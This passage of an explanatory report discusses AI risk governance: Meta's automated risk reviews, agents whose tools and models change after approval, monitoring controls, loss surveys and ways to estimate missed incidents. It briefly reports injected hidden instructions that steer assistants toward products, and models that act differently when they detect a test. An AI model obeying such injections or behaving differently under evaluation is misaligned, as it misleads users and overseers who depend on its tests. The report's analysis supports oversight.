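In the matrix, developers rated the impact of duties that helped users or themselves as high, and that of formal risk management and technical documentation, which they thought mainly served auditors, as low. But outsiders need those records to check a company's claims. So although developers are well placed to decide how to meet a duty, somebody else may have to insist on the duties they consider pointless.

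The study covered one small company with unusually willing leaders, and colleagues may have been polite about a workshop that Jarvers ran himself. An outside researcher helped run it and took notes, which reduces that risk. The study documents activity and one useful product change. It did not measure whether customers or workers suffered less harm, and eight weeks would have been too short to find out.

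### Automated risk reviews at Meta

For years, teams of people at Meta had reviewed new features on its platforms for threats to privacy, dangers to children and the spread of false or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. An AI system would approve most updates, including important changes to algorithms, safety features and the rules for sharing content.

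The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that product teams would fill in a questionnaire and an automated system would assess the risks from their answers. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle complex cases, and that products in the EU would go through a separate process. However, Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* reports that Meta was considering AI reviews even for risks to young people, violent content and misinformation. Both accounts could be true if Meta was considering AI reviews only for minor updates in those areas.

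Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, disputed NPR's description. He said in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," though he confirmed that Meta would use AI to streamline reviews. The dispute is partly about what counts as a decision. If a person writes a rule and software applies it to thousands of updates, Meta can say that a person decided, but a critic can object that nobody looked at each one. Either way, the result depends on the product team's answers, which will leave out any danger the team doesn't recognise.

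These accounts date from mid-2025, when the change was still mostly a plan, so they do not show how many reviews Meta has since automated or how many mistakes the system makes.

TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025) describes faster launches as the aim of Meta's plan. Automation could also improve the remaining human reviews. If reviewers have 2,000 hours a month for 1,000 updates, they can spend two hours on each. If software clears 900 of those updates, they can spend 20 hours on each of the 100 difficult cases that remain. But if the company also dismisses 90% of its reviewers, those cases still get only two hours each.

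The former executive in TechRepublic's headline thought the change would create higher risks, and current and former employees told NPR that AI might overlook serious dangers that people would notice. However, The Decoder quotes a statement in which Meta described language models as starting to outperform people in some policy areas. These claims are compatible, because software may be better at finding known problems and worse at finding new ones. The numbers in this table are invented:

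| Type of harm | Harmful updates | Found by people | Found by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 82 |

The software finds more harmful updates overall but misses nine of the ten unfamiliar ones. A company that measured only the total caught would conclude that automation had made its reviews safer. The missed updates could also do the most damage, since nobody would have prepared a response.

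Having people check a random sample of automatic approvals would gradually show a company roughly how often the software fails, but most harmful updates would still reach users. If the software approves 900 updates a month and nine are harmful, a 5% sample would include a harmful one about every two months. The company could find more by also having people review any update that uses a new technology, reaches a new group of users or produces unusual answers to the questionnaire.

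### Agents that change after approval

A review before launch is useful only if the system stays roughly the same afterwards, and an AI agent may not. Suppose a central team approves an agent in January that reads employees' calendars and suggests meeting times. In March, a department lets it read confidential files and send emails. In May, the supplier replaces the underlying model, and by then the agent also remembers months of conversations. The agent can now leak trade secrets, even though nobody has launched a new product.

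Combinations of tools are particularly hard to review. An agent may be safe if it can only read confidential files or only send emails, but an agent that can do both can send the files to a stranger. The number of pairs to review also grows faster than the number of tools, from 10 pairs with five tools to 45 with ten.

An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone at the company modifying it. Microsoft's researchers found websites whose "summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions that could direct an assistant to favour certain products in future recommendations. The researchers also found that some models behave differently when they detect a test, for example by complying more often with harmful requests that seem hypothetical. Tests before launch may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves afterwards.

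Microsoft now describes a broad shift from assessing systems at one point in time to governing them continuously. Its newer controls give each AI agent an identity, limit the tools and data it can use, record its actions, and let administrators block it. Microsoft sells many of these controls to customers.

Google uses similar limits for the agent in its Chrome browser. A separate AI model checks each action the agent proposes and can veto any that don't fit the user's request. The agent can interact only with data related to the task, and it needs the user's confirmation before it buys something, posts on social media or uses a password.

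With controls like these, a central team can approve a set of limits instead of a fixed product. It then has to decide in advance which changes require a new decision. The following rules are one possibility:

| Change after approval | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new tool or access to more data | Software blocks the change until somebody reviews the new combination |
| The supplier replaces the model | The team repeats the original tests before the agent continues |
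| A new group of people starts using the agent | The department updates the impact assessment |
| The logs show unusual actions | An administrator suspends the agent and investigates |

Such limits stop an agent from taking forbidden actions, but they help less when it does a permitted task badly. An agent with permission to email job applicants could send every one of them an unjustified rejection. Requiring a person to confirm actions may not help much either if the agent sends 200 requests a day, since people will probably start approving them without reading. Continuous oversight therefore still needs somebody with time to review what agents produce, and each new agent adds to that work.

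### Surveys of losses, and why a better team may record more incidents

Few surveys connect how companies govern AI with what goes wrong. One exception is *AI in Motion* (2026), which Dubai Future Foundation produced with IBM. In its survey of 1,006 executives, organisations with what it calls "orchestration-led" governance had 29% lower costs from AI irregularities than other organisations.

Orchestration here presumably means coordinating and controlling a company's AI systems with shared software, which IBM sells. The figure compares ways of controlling AI rather than companies with and without a central team. Better-run companies may also be more likely to buy such software, and would then have lower losses even without it.

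The executives surveyed may also not know the full extent of their losses. Nearly seven in ten said they could not fully see which AI their teams were using, and only one in four organisations knew where its AI was in use. A company can't count losses from systems it doesn't know about. This undercount could be greater at badly governed companies, in which case the true difference would be larger than 29%.

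Counts of incidents have the same problem. Suppose a company has 50 harmful AI incidents in a year and notices 26 of them. It then sets up a central team, which prevents some incidents and makes the others easier to report. The next year, there are 40 incidents and the company notices 31. Incidents have fallen by 20%, but the number noticed has risen by 19%, so a manager who judged the team by that number might close it.

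The number of legal breaches a company reports also depends on how well it can detect them. A company without logs may never discover that its recruitment tool has treated women unfairly, whereas one with good logs can find and report the problem. Microsoft's 600 cases could reflect faulty products, diligent outside researchers or a broad definition of a case. A fall in that number next year would be a good sign only if people had looked for cases just as hard.

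### Data that would settle the matter

Companies could estimate how many incidents they miss by comparing two independent sources, as biologists do when they count fish by catching, marking and releasing some and then catching a second batch. In the company's first year, suppose its own staff found 10 incidents and outsiders found 20, with four on both lists. Staff had found four of the outsiders' 20, or one in five. If they found one in five of all incidents, there were about 50:

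10 × 20 ÷ 4 = 50

In the second year, staff found 28 incidents and outsiders found 10, with seven on both lists. The estimate is now 28 × 10 ÷ 7, or 40. The company can therefore see that harm fell even though it recorded more incidents. The method works only if an incident that staff find is no more likely than any other to reach outsiders, and it needs more cases than this to be precise. Staff and outsiders both tend to notice serious incidents, so a company should estimate serious and minor ones separately.

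Publishing these estimates would show trends, but not whether a central team had caused them. Finding the cause would require comparing similar systems with and without central review. Very little such research exists, and Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies.

Serious harm is too rare for one company to find out whether central review prevents it by comparing systems with and without review. If one system in 200 caused serious harm in its first year and central review halved that rate, researchers would need about 9,400 systems with central review and 9,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a shared register covering many companies could provide that many. Each company would have to report how severe each incident was, as well as how many systems it had and how widely people used them, because rates can't be calculated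 from a list of incidents alone.

Faults are more common than injuries, so a single company could study faults on its own. It could randomly assign medium-risk projects to review by the central team or by the department, while still sending every high-risk project to the central team. After approval, independent testers who don't know which group a system belongs to would look for serious faults. If they found faults in 20% of the systems reviewed by departments and 10% of those reviewed by the central team, about 200 systems in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Microsoft reviews nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features a year, so it could probably finish such a trial in that time.

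The testers should also record how long each review took and how many harmless projects the reviewers stopped. A central team that halved the number of faults by refusing half of all proposals might have done no better than if it had chosen which ones to refuse at random.

Evidence on breaches of the law will take longer because the EU's main duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, do not apply until December 2027. Regulators could then inspect a random sample of companies and publish how many with a central team, and how many without one, had broken the rules. Relying on complaints would repeat the problem with Deloitte's report, because regulators would hear mostly about systems that outsiders could examine.
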